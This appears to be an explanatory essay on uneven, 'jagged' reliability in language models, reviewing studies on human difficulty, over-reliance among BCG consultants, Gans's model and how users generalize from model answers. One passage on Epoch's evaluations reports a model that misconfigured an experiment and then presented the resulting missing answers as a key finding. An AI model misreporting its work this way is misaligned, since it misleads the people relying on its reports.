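In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) started from how hard tasks are for people rather than from known model failures. They tested 32 models from OpenAI's GPT family, Meta's LLaMA family, and the BLOOM family from the research project BigScience. The newest, including GPT-4, came out in 2023. The tasks were adding numbers of up to 100 digits, solving anagrams, naming the largest city within a given distance of another, answering science questions, and editing or reformatting information.

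The researchers asked people how likely an average person would be to fail such questions. They then fitted a measurable feature of each task, such as the number of carries in a sum, to these expectations. On the resulting scale from 0 to 100, unscrambling *efe* (*fee*) rates 18, *ngiotuq* (*quoting*) rates 50 and *elmtweoascnednkg* (*acknowledgements*) rates 97. They also worded the questions for each task in 15 different ways to reduce the influence of any single wording.

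Accuracy fell as human difficulty rose, and the correlations were high for nearly every combination of model family and task. For example, models did worse on long anagrams than on short ones, as a user might expect. Human difficulty was a useful guide to accuracy on these five tasks, but this doesn't hold everywhere. On one set of mathematics problems, the correlation with human difficulty was zero.

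Zhou and colleagues found almost no range of difficulty, even among easy questions, in which a model's errors disappeared. The one exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect from the easiest questions up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60 percent accuracy even on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor, GPT-3.5-turbo, mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones.

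These two results are compatible. If a model's accuracy fell steadily from 85 percent on the easiest questions to 10 percent on the hardest, human difficulty would predict its errors very well, but the model would still get about one in seven of the easiest questions wrong. People who see a model succeed at something hard tend to assume that it is more likely to get easier questions right and that it can be relied on to do so. The study supports only the first assumption.

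In one of the paper's examples, a model that can add 50-digit numbers may fail at "Add 3913 and 92" but succeed when the user types "3913 + 92 =". A person who could do the long sum might occasionally slip on the short one too, but the wording would hardly matter. However, "easy" was relative in this study. People expected the average person to fail at unscrambling *efe* 18 percent of the time, so a model that made no errors at that level would have done better than people expected of each other.

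#### More right answers and more wrong ones

The claim in the paper's title, that models became less reliable, depends on separating wrong answers from cases where the model gives no real answer. Early models often produced text that did not answer the question at all. Later ones nearly always gave a plausible answer. For illustration, suppose two models answer 100 questions each:

| | Right | No answer | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of all that were not right |
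|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 30 | 50 | 20 | 20 of 70 = 29% |
| Newer model | 60 | 5 | 35 | 35 of 40 = 88% |

A newer model can be right twice as often as an older one and still give more wrong answers, because it declines to answer less often. Zhou and colleagues found this pattern as developers made models larger and trained them to follow instructions. Unlike a sensible person, the models did not decline more often as questions got harder.

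Whether this makes the newer model less reliable depends on how people use it. In the invented table, 60 percent of the older model's answers are right (30 of 50), compared with 63 percent of the newer model's (60 of 95). Someone who acts on every answer is therefore slightly better off with the newer model, but someone who treated the lack of an answer as a warning is worse off.

The study didn't include reasoning models or models that can use tools, and all 32 models it tested are now obsolete. In an online document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures from somewhat newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They call the examples anecdotal, so the collection shows that such errors still occurred in 2024 but not how often.

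### "No competent person would make this mistake"

The usual conclusion from an absurd error is that the model doesn't really have the ability in question, and that its more impressive successes must be hollow. Written out in full, the argument goes as follows:

1. The model got an easy question wrong.
2. A person who had the ability that the question tests would have gotten it right.
3. Nothing else about the question gets in the model's way more than it would get in a person's.
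4. So the model lacks the ability.
5. Anything that lacks this ability also lacks the more advanced abilities that normally go with it.
6. So the model's success at advanced tasks does not reflect real ability.

People rarely state the premise about other obstacles, or the one about advanced abilities, because both are usually true of people.

The claim about what a competent person would do also deserves some scrutiny. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner complains that critics examine the machine's score closely but hardly examine the human standard. He calls judging machines by an inflated idea of human ability "anthropofabulation". For instance, more than a quarter of the people who answered the car wash question in Wunderlich's test chose to walk, although they presumably knew what a car wash was for.

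#### Obstacles that have nothing to do with the ability

Babies drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they don't know that unsupported objects fall. When psychologists showed infants puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in the air, the infants looked longer at the floating ones, as if surprised.

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that researchers should treat machines as developmental psychologists treat infants. Before they conclude that a machine lacks an ability, they should check whether something more superficial got in the way. One method is to put people under the machine's constraints. Some image-recognition programs had to pick from a fixed list of labels and could not answer "gray stripes". They confidently labelled patterns of visual noise as, say, a crossword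 puzzle. The mistake seems like one no person would make, but when people had to choose from labels on the same list, they agreed with the program more often than chance would predict.

Another method is to put the machine under human constraints. Changes to a picture that are too small for people to notice can make a program mistake a cat for a dog. When researchers added a simulated retina to such programs, fooling the programs took larger changes, and the changed pictures looked like dogs to people too, at least when seen briefly.

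Firestone wrote about image recognition, but the approach also works well for "strawberry". A person given the ID numbers of three tokens instead of the word, with only a vague memory of how each token is spelled, would probably miscount the letters too.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024) apply the idea to language models in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. They observe that researchers readily accept that a model can score well on a test without having the ability it is meant to measure, but seldom consider that a model with the ability can score badly. They call the assumption that failure always means the ability is missing "auxiliary oversight", and they describe several kinds of obstacle that can make a capable model fail.

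A model can fail an easy task because the task also requires a skill other than the one being tested. Models did well on letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" (MNQ), but did worse when the alphabet was scrambled. One team took this as a sign that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Another replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which models of the time did badly without running a program. People have to keep track of positions too, but they can look back at the alphabet on the page. Millière and Rathkopf think that the difficulty with counting could explain why the models did worse on the scrambled version.

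Differences in preparation can also make capable models do worse than people. In a study of sentences with clauses nested inside one another, people outperformed language models at matching subjects with verbs, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as the people or better.

A model can also fail an easy task because it has done too little computation. One experimental model can revise its internal state many times before it answers. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about somebody who was making lamps out of glow sticks and jars, and who needed bigger jars because "the ____ were too big". After a few revisions the model favored *jars*, but after more it favored the correct answer, *glow sticks*. Someone who stopped it early would have concluded that it could not understand the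 sentence.

Finally, a network may fail a task because something disrupts a working method it has learned. For example, small networks trained on a form of addition can learn a general procedure and still give wrong answers for a while, because sums they memorized earlier interfere with it.

#### How strong the evidence is

This defense is weak because people can nearly always find an obstacle to blame for a model's failure. Such an excuse is only a guess until someone removes the suspected obstacle and sees whether the model then succeeds. The excuse for "strawberry" passes this test, because models count letters much better after writing them out.

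Until somebody runs that test, a failure is still evidence that the ability is missing. The evidence is weaker the more often a system with the ability would fail anyway. Suppose that a person or model without the ability fails a question 90 percent of the time, and that we start out undecided about whether the ability is there. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Chance of failing despite having the ability | Chance that the ability is there after one failure |
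|---|---|---|
| A person | 1% | 1 ÷ (1 + 90) ≈ 1% |
| A model with an unknown obstacle | 30% | 30 ÷ (30 + 90) = 25% |

A person who fails an easy task almost certainly lacks the ability it tests, but the same failure by a model leaves a lot of doubt about whether the model lacks it. Repeated failures on differently worded questions would reduce that doubt, unless all the questions contained the same obstacle.

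Millière and Rathkopf also object to the opposite mistake of dismissing a model's success because it reached the answer in a way a person wouldn't. A network that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if no person adds like that, whereas one that has only stored a list of sums cannot, since it will fail on the first sum that isn't on the list. This is the useful distinction for prediction because it concerns which further questions the model will get right.

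#### When the failure is real

Even if a model really can't count objects in a picture, concluding that it has no real mathematical ability requires assuming that failing such an easy task rules out that ability. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject that assumption and compare such failures with optical illusions. People can see two equal lines as unequal even after measuring them. The mistake would look ridiculous to a system that didn't share the illusion, but nobody concludes from it that people are incapable of geometry.

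Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that systems which work differently from us should be expected to fail in different places. They discuss the image programs that mistook slightly altered pictures. In 2015, Goodfellow and colleagues compared such programs to a Potemkin village, impressive on ordinary pictures but exposed as a fake on unusual ones, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also took the errors as a sign that the programs' abilities were superficial. But a 2019 study by Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the pictures that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that the programs were using different cues from ours. They call this "strange intelligence", in contrast to the "familiar intelligence" of typical people, and acknowledge that both terms are relative to us.

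The comparison with illusions supports the fairly modest conclusion that a system can have a serious blind spot and still be very capable elsewhere. It is less reassuring for anyone who has to use the system, because a new model comes with no catalogue of its blind spots. Designers can allow for human illusions because people largely share them and psychologists have studied them for well over a century.

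Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, so a model's abilities are not entirely separate. A long run of failures on easy tasks would therefore be some evidence against its general ability, though a single miscount is very little evidence.

### Failures that do show a missing ability

Removing the obstacles can also confirm that an ability is missing. Firestone's example is Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee whom researchers raised among people and taught sign language. Chimpanzees cannot produce the sounds of English, so their failure to speak it is little evidence that they can't learn a language, but signing avoided that problem. Nim learned some vocabulary and short phrases but never learned the grammar that lets people build new sentences, which made it more reasonable to conclude that chimpanzees can't learn it.

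Firestone's best candidate for a deep difference between machines and people was judging whether two shapes are the same. Researchers trained nine image-recognition networks on simple visual puzzles. The networks readily learned to tell whether one shape was inside another or whether two shapes touched, but they did little better than guessing at whether two shapes were the same. Blurry vision did not explain this failure, and people and machines had the same two answers to choose from. Firestone concluded that the difference was probably deep.

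The research behind this example suggested that networks which pass information in only one direction, without feedback, were fundamentally unable to learn such relations well. Within a year of Firestone's article, *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski et al., 2021) presented evidence that feedback might not be necessary for visual reasoning puzzles. The nine networks may well have lacked the concept of sameness, but their failure was a poor basis for predicting what other networks of the same general kind could learn.

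The visual errors in Humanity's First Exam are harder to classify. Extra reasoning helped little, so most of them probably don't come from too little thinking time. They could still come from poor perception or from trouble with the task itself, such as keeping count. One could test this by listing the coffee mugs in words, stating whether each has steam rising from it, and asking the model how many don't. If the model correctly answered four every time, the problem would lie in reading the picture, but if it still miscounted, the case for a missing ability would be much stronger.

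### What users need

Someone deciding whether to use a model may not care whether it fails because it lacks an ability or because it didn't use one it has. If a company has a model read 10,000 delivery forms and it misreads 3 percent of them, 300 forms are wrong either way. Kelly and colleagues argue that for automated, urgent or critical work, people need to be confident that a model will succeed every time. Its worst performance is then more relevant than its best.

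The right fix depends on the cause of the failure. If a model is right on 80 percent of independent tries, taking the most common of five answers raises its accuracy to about 94 percent, even if all the wrong answers agree. If it misreads the same picture the same way every time, asking five times adds expense without improving accuracy. A model that miscounts letters can use a line of code to count them instead.

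Having people check the answers does not reliably catch errors, even on easy questions. In a second study by Zhou and colleagues, participants judged whether models' answers were right and often accepted wrong ones. Models made few errors and people missed few of them only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, probably because both are simple to check. A person can confirm that *quoting* is an anagram of *ngiotuq* by comparing the letters, but few people know offhand which is the largest city within 98 kilometers of Altea.

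## Consultants working with GPT-4

Participants in Zhou and colleagues' second study only had to say whether a finished answer was right. People who use a model at work also have to decide which tasks to give it, and a bad choice can make the work worse than it would have been without the model. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with management consultants that measured both the gains and the losses from using a model.

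The working paper "Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier" introduced the phrase "jagged technological frontier" in September 2023, ten months before Karpathy's post on jagged intelligence. The frontier separates tasks that people do better with AI from tasks that they do worse with it, and tasks that seem equally hard can fall on opposite sides.

Defined this way, the frontier depends on the user as well as the model. If a model solves a certain kind of problem 70 percent of the time, copying its answers would raise the score of someone who solves half of these problems alone and lower the score of someone who solves 85 percent.

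### Two assignments

The participants were 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), mostly early in their careers. Each first did a task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to do a similar task without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to write good prompts. The consultants had reason to try hard, because supervisors heard about the best fifth and the worst 5 percent lost a credit that counts toward the annual bonus.

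About half of the consultants (385) planned the launch of a new shoe. This assignment had 18 parts, such as proposing ten ideas for a neglected market or sport, dividing customers into groups, and writing a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do these parts well when given simple prompts. The other 373 instead got a business case about a company's brands, which the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without a lot of guidance.

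| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shoe launch** | | | |
| Average grade, from 1 to 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Parts completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Minutes to reach the last part | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| **Brand case** | | | |
| Right recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Average grade for coherence, from 1 to 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the shoe launch, the consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2 percent more parts than the control group, worked 25.1 percent faster and got grades about 32 percent higher. Business students did the original grading. Graders trained in shoe design regraded all 18 parts and found an even larger improvement. When graders with similar training rated only the creativity of individual shoe ideas, the gain was 12 to 14 percent.

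On the brand case, GPT-4 lowered accuracy by about 19 percentage points, averaged over the two groups that had it. (The paper's abstract says these consultants were "19% less likely" to be right, but relative to 84.5 percent the drop is 23 percent.)

### Why the wrong recommendation looked convincing

The researchers based the task on the kind of case BCG uses in job interviews. Each consultant received a spreadsheet of financial data, along with notes from interviews with company insiders, and had to tell the chief executive which brand had the most potential for growth and how to improve it. A few details in the interviews changed what the figures meant, although the spreadsheet seemed complete on its own. A consultant who missed those details would recommend the wrong brand.

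*What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, 2026) reports that GPT-4 handled the surface-level figures correctly but missed the clue in the interviews. A consultant who checked its calculations would therefore have found no errors.

The writing gave no warning either. Graders who did not know the right answer scored each recommendation for clarity, coherence and persuasiveness. Adding the estimated effect of GPT-4 to the control group's averages gives roughly these grades:

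| | Right recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| GPT-4 and training | 7.4 | 6.8 |

Only 20 people in the control group gave the wrong recommendation, so the differences between the two columns may be due to chance. The differences between the rows are clearer. Wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 got better grades than right ones written without it.

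Assuming a human-like competence profile could plausibly do harm here. A manager who gets a clear, well-argued recommendation from a colleague can reasonably guess that the colleague read the interviews carefully, because people who write good analyses have usually done the reading. But GPT-4 could produce the same kind of text after missing the most important thing in the notes.

### Over-reliance without any assumption about profiles

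Dell'Acqua and colleagues attribute the drop to over-reliance and make the separate claim that consultants could not easily see where the frontier was. One consultant might copy GPT-4's recommendation because they believe that anything that writes and calculates so well can also combine figures with interviews. Another might copy it because checking is tedious. Research on *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice, goes back to at least the 1990s, long before chatbots like GPT-4 existed.

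Consultants with GPT-4 finished the brand case 7 to 11 minutes sooner, although BCG did not reward speed. They may have thought further checking was unnecessary, or they may have been glad to finish.

A rough calculation suggests how many of them GPT-4 misled. Suppose that it always recommended the wrong brand, and that the consultants who ignored it did as well as the control group. If a share *f* of the consultants followed it, then

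accuracy = (1 − *f*) × 84.5%.

An accuracy of 70.6 percent gives *f* = 16 percent, and 60 percent gives *f* = 29 percent. These are minimums, because if GPT-4 was sometimes right, more consultants must have followed it to produce the same drop. Nearly everyone who had GPT-4 used it at least once, so some evidently used it and still answered correctly.

The training seems to have made consultants perform worse, but the difference between the two GPT-4 groups was about 10 points and could be due to chance. If the effect is real, learning to write better prompts did not help consultants notice when to distrust GPT-4's replies, and may have made them more confident.

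The design also limits what the experiment can show about how people form expectations. Nobody did both assignments, so the consultants working on the brand case had not just seen GPT-4 do well on the shoe assignment and brought whatever expectations they already had. The experiment varied who could use GPT-4, and the paper reports no measurement of what the consultants thought it could do.

The size of the drop is weak evidence of how often AI harms consultants' work, because the researchers deliberately looked for a case that people would solve and GPT-4 would not. They went through several rounds of testing to get both assignments onto the intended sides of the frontier, and they acknowledge that having a single case of this kind is a limitation. The case shows that GPT-4 could make skilled people worse at a job they knew, but a random sample of BCG's work might have contained few or many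 such cases.

The claim that the two assignments were about equally hard rests mainly on their designers' judgment, because one was graded from 1 to 10 and the other was marked right or wrong, so the scores can't be compared. The researchers' preregistered plan did not mention a jagged frontier or describe the tasks in detail. The comparison between groups is still sound because the researchers assigned access to GPT-4 at random, but the frontier is an interpretation of the results, not a hypothesis they had committed to testing.

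The consultants used the April 2023 version of GPT-4, and a current model might well find the clue in the interviews. Dell'Acqua and colleagues expect more tasks to fall inside the frontier as new models come out.

#### Experiments that could separate the explanations

To test whether misjudging GPT-4's abilities caused the drop, researchers would have to measure or change what people expect of it. The simplest way is to ask consultants, before they see GPT-4's answer, how likely it is to solve the brand case. If misjudgment is the cause, those with the highest estimates should be misled most often.

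A stronger test would randomly vary people's expectations of GPT-4. The consultants given the brand case had a similar case as their baseline task, about which of the company's sales channels had the most potential. Some participants could watch GPT-4 solve that baseline case, while others watched it do something unrelated, such as translating a letter. If people assume a human-like profile, those who saw it solve the similar case should trust it more with the brand case.

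Researchers could tell another group of consultants GPT-4's actual success rate on cases like this. If that group did just as badly, a mistaken belief about GPT-4's abilities would be unlikely to be the main cause. The consultants' experiment didn't measure what people expect of a model after seeing one of its answers, but other studies have.

### Gans's model of users who know only the average

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, shows mathematically that uneven reliability can cause losses even if users make no false assumptions. He considers users who know how good a model is on average but cannot tell how good it is at the task in front of them.

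The model works as follows:

1. Every task is a point on a line, and similar tasks are close together.
2. The right answer varies randomly along the line. Answers to neighboring tasks are similar, and they tend to differ more as the distance grows.
3. The AI has the exact answer at certain scattered points. For a task between two of them, it draws a straight line from one known answer to the other and reads off a value.
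4. The user gains 1 − (error ÷ *q*) from relying on the AI, and 0 from doing without it. The number *q* is the user's tolerance for error, which is low when mistakes are costly or hard to check.

For a task at distance *d* from one end of a gap of length *X*, the expected squared error is

*d*(*X* − *d*) ÷ *X*.

It is zero at both ends of the gap and largest in the middle, where it equals *X*/4. It averages *X*/6 over the whole gap, so long gaps are worse than short ones.

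Gans compares the line to a bridge whose pillars are alternately 2 and 8 meters apart. The average gap is 5 meters. But of every 10 meters, somebody crossing the bridge walks 2 on a short span and 8 on a long one, so the average gap that this person experiences is

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters.

A randomly chosen task is more likely to fall in a long gap because long gaps contain more tasks. Statisticians call this the *inspection paradox*.

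If the tolerance *q* is 1, a user who goes by the 5-meter average expects an error of 5/6 = 0.83 and a gain of 0.17 per task, so they decide to use the AI. The true average error is 6.8/6 = 1.13, so they lose 0.13 per task on average. The table compares this user with two who know more, first for the original bridge and then for one with twice as many pillars.

| | Gaps of 2 and 8 | Gaps of 1 and 4 |
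|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 5 | 2.5 |
| Average gap that a user experiences | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| Gain per task from using the AI for everything | −0.13 | 0.43 |
| Gain for a user who can tell short gaps from long ones | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Gain for a user who knows the expected error on each task | 0.24 | 0.43 |

On the original bridge, a user who knows the true average should not use the AI and therefore gains nothing. A user who can tell the gaps apart relies on it only in the short ones, which hold a fifth of the tasks, and gains 0.2 × (1 − 2/6) = 0.13. A user who knows the expected error on each task can also rely on the AI near the ends of the long gaps, and uses it for about 43 percent of all tasks. Gans's central result is that an AI that is not worth using blindly can still be valuable to someone who can tell where it works.

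With twice as many pillars, the expected error in the middle of the longest gap is 4/4 = 1, which is just tolerable, so everybody should use the AI for everything, and knowing where it is weak adds nothing. The gaps are still uneven, however. Users still spend 80 percent of their time in the longer ones, and somebody who tolerates less error would again have to know which tasks to avoid. In Gans's general version, which scatters the known points at random, the average gap users experience is twice the plain average, however many points there are.

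Gans doesn't consider users with false beliefs about where the AI is reliable, but the same numbers can be used to calculate the losses such beliefs could cause. Someone who mistook the long gaps for the safe ones, and used the AI only there, would get 0.8 × (1 − 8/6) = −0.27 per task, twice the loss from using it for everything. The human-like profile assumption could have this effect if the tasks that people find easy were mostly the ones where a model was weak. If human difficulty were a fairly good guide to the model's reliability, the assumption would be imperfect but still useful.

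The difference between 5 and 6.8 meters depends on how the benchmark samples tasks. A benchmark that counts each gap once gives 5, while one that samples tasks in proportion to how often users face them gives 6.8, so it would not mislead users about the average. Gans notes that benchmarks may draw too heavily on areas where training data are plentiful, but the paper does not measure how far real ones do. Knowing where an AI works is valuable either way, because even the correct average was not enough to make the AI useful on the original bridge.

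Gans's model makes the less interesting explanation of the consultants' results more credible, since it shows that people can do worse by relying on AI without holding any mistaken theory about it. The model fits their situation only loosely, because its users either accept the AI's answer or do without it, while the consultants could check the answer against the interviews themselves. Gans also shows that users are slow to learn where an AI is reliable when tasks differ in many ways, so a few weeks of practice might not have helped the consultants much.

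### Two models with nearly the same score

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a single index. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied at the top of it. Epoch also gave these two and four other models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six models met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task.

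Each percentage is the share of requirements met on a task's checklist. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), a report on an earlier round in October, warns that a model scoring 65 percent has not necessarily done 65 percent of the job. It may have met the easier requirements, and a person still has to find and fix the rest.

One failure in that round resembles the brand case. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. A human researcher who can design and run such an experiment would usually suspect the setup first, but someone who read only the write-up would have had little reason to suspect it.

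The October round, which included the previous versions of the same two models, also shows why it is hard to say how much the index can predict. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives their index scores as 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, and both averaged 65 percent on Epoch's own work. Their successors also had similar index scores but differed by 17 points at work. Even the earlier pair had different strengths, as GPT-6 Astra set a record on the mathematics part of the index but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

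Another test of professional work put the newer models in the opposite order. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on *GDPx*, a set of 206 tasks from eleven fields that include law, finance and chip design, although *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) calls it bad at software engineering. Real work, like the benchmarks, requires a mixture of abilities, so an employer who read only one of these two reports would have bought a different model from one who read only the other.

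Epoch's 17-point figure is also less precise than it looks. The October round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so a difference of 50 points on one task moves the average by about 4.5 points. Epoch had also dropped a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Removing tasks that models can do makes it less surprising that no model met the standard on the rest.

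Expecting two models with the same index score to work equally well means treating ability as a single quantity, which does not require assuming that models have a human-like competence profile. An employer who regarded two job applicants with the same exam marks as interchangeable would make the same mistake. The buyer of an AI model is much like Gans's user, who knows the model's average performance but needs to know how it will perform on one task.

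The consultants' experiment is also not a reliable guide to which tasks to hand over now. In 2023, GPT-4 improved consultants' work on open-ended tasks such as inventing shoes, but made it worse on a case that required analyzing data. In Epoch's October round, the models did better at clearly defined tasks, including data analysis, than at open-ended ones that required judgment. The comparison is rough because the first experiment measured people working with a model, while Epoch measured models alone. Still, a consultant who learned in 2023 to use AI for ideas but not for data analysis would have had good reason to check whether that still made sense.

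## How people generalize from one model answer to another

A business owner who wants a language model to answer clients' emails will probably not find a benchmark for that job. They will try a few requests, see how the model does, and decide from the results what else to give it. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, set out to measure that last step. They describe it with a *human generalization function*, written

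b(*x* | *x′*, *f*),

which is a person's belief, from 0 to 1, that model *f* will answer question *x* correctly, after the person has seen its answer to another question *x′*. The human-like profile assumption is one form this function could take. Someone who makes it reacts to a model's answer as they would to the same answer from a person.

### How a better model can do worse in use

Let *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) be 1 if the model answers question *x* correctly and 0 if it doesn't. A benchmark has a fixed mix of questions, in which question *x* has the share p(*x*), so a model's score is

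Σ p(*x*) *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*)).

Outside a benchmark, people choose the questions. If h(*x* | *f*) is the share of question *x* among those they give to model *f*, its performance in use is

Σ h(*x* | *f*) *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*)).

The second mix depends on the model, because people give a model the tasks they believe it can do. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. Model 1 can do only arithmetic. Model 2 can also do multivariable calculus, which deals with functions of several quantities, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. Suppose there are ten questions on each of these three subjects.

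| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 10 right | 10 right |
| Single-variable calculus | 0 right | 0 right |
| Multivariable calculus | 0 right | 10 right |
| Score on all 30 questions | 33% | 67% |
| What the user gives it | 10 arithmetic questions | All 30 questions |
| Performance in use | 10 of 10 = 100% | 20 of 30 = 67% |

Model 2 is at least as good as model 1 on every question. But its user has seen it solve multivariable problems and concludes that it can do all the mathematics here, because a person who solved those problems could. Model 2 makes its ten errors on questions that nobody would have given to model 1, because model 1's user correctly judged that it could only do arithmetic.

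The user of model 2 gets ten more right answers but also ten wrong ones, so whether they are worse off depends on how much harm an error does. If a right answer adds 1 to a model's value and a wrong one subtracts *c*, model 1 is worth 10 and model 2 is worth 20 − 10*c*. Model 2 is the worse choice only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. A user who knew about the gap would give model 2 only 20 questions and get 20 right answers.

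The paper also proves that such a reversal is possible for almost any two models. If the better model gets at least one question wrong and the weaker model gets at least one right, the weaker model will do better when users ask each model only that question. Real users don't choose questions this way, so the proof doesn't show how often reversals happen. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, gives a more practical condition. An organization loses more in use than the benchmark suggests exactly when its most common tasks are the ones the system handles worst. Finding out whether people's expectations lead them to such tasks requires measuring those expectations.

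### What people concluded from one answer

Vafa and colleagues recruited people online and showed each person 15 pairs of questions. Respondents first estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered the other question and could revise their estimate. The 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks and ranged from law and chemistry to logic puzzles and movie recommendations. The researchers collected 18,972 examples. Each of the last 492 combines responses from at least eight people.

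For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. A right answer about a television sitcom, for example, has little effect on whether people think a model can do basic arithmetic. The researchers wanted more cases in which beliefs did change, so after each stage of the survey they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs. They then showed more of those pairs in the next stage. The share of changed beliefs in the full data is therefore higher than it would be for random pairs.

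Wrong answers affected people's beliefs more than right answers did. When the researchers applied the trained BERT model to 10,000 random pairs, it gave an average probability of 46 percent that a person would change their belief after a wrong answer, and 32 percent after a right one. People's actual responses followed the same pattern.

Changing a belief more after a failure than after a success is not necessarily a bias. Suppose someone gives a model an 80 percent chance on question A and a 70 percent chance on question B. If success at A would raise their estimate for B to 75 percent, failure at A must lower it to 50 percent, because the two estimates, weighted by the chances of success and failure, must average to the current 70 percent (0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 50 = 70). Failure moves the estimate four times as far because it was less expected. A 5-point change is also easier to ignore than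 a 20-point one, and the survey respondents may have left out small changes.

Some of the reactions followed the order in which people learn things. According to the fitted model, respondents who saw a language model answer a basic question about color correctly were unlikely to change their minds about whether it could answer a difficult chemistry question, but those who saw it answer wrongly were more likely to. One respondent explained that the language model "had a problem with an easy question", which is usually sound reasoning about a person.

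#### How predictable the reactions were

The researchers used the AUC ("area under the curve") to measure how well BERT predicted which pairs of questions changed people's beliefs. If one pair that changed beliefs and one that did not are picked at random, the AUC is the chance that the predictor gives the first a higher probability of a change. Random guessing scores 0.5, and perfect prediction scores 1.

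| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Only whether the first answer was right | 0.60 |
| That, and whether both questions come from the same task | 0.69 |
| BERT, trained on the survey | 0.81 |
| Llama-2 13B, trained on the survey | 0.79 |
| GPT-4, shown ten examples | 0.64 |

BERT's AUC of 0.81 means that people's reactions shared a good deal of structure that could be learned from the text of the questions. GPT-4 was much worse at predicting them. Vafa and colleagues suggest that larger models may have lost some of the relevant information, but the comparison is uneven because BERT was trained on 18,480 examples and GPT-4 was given ten. Of the two Llama-2 models trained on the survey, the larger one did better.

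### Testing eight models against these expectations

The researchers then drew 500 random pairs of questions and gave the same questions to eight models, all from 2024 or earlier. They used the BERT model to estimate how confident a person would be about the second question after seeing a model's answer to the first. Each pair earned a score of

- *b* if the model's second answer was right, and
- α(1 − *b*) if it was wrong,

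where *b* is the estimated belief and α is the weight on errors. They divided the total by the highest total possible for that model, so the result lies between 0 and 1. Each α corresponds to a user who relies on a model only above a certain level of confidence, α/(1 + α). With α = 1 that threshold is 50 percent, and with α = 99 it is 99 percent.

| Threshold | Alpaca 7B | Llama-2 70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
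|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scored highest at the 50 percent threshold and lowest at the 99 percent threshold, where Alpaca, a small model from Stanford, scored highest. Vafa and colleagues conclude that people become overconfident in the largest models after a short interaction, and that more capable models can therefore do worse where mistakes have serious consequences.

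The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weak. The gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca at 99 percent is only 0.013, and the paper gives no margin of error. The researchers also tried a second scoring rule, under which GPT-4 was still the best model at 95 percent and came last only at 99 percent.

In the last row, an error counts 99 times as much as a success, so the score is almost entirely the average doubt, 1 − *b*, about questions that the model got wrong. GPT-4's 0.379 therefore implies that people would have given it roughly a 62 percent chance on the questions it missed, and Alpaca's 0.392 implies about 61 percent. Someone who required 99 percent confidence before using a model would rarely have used either.

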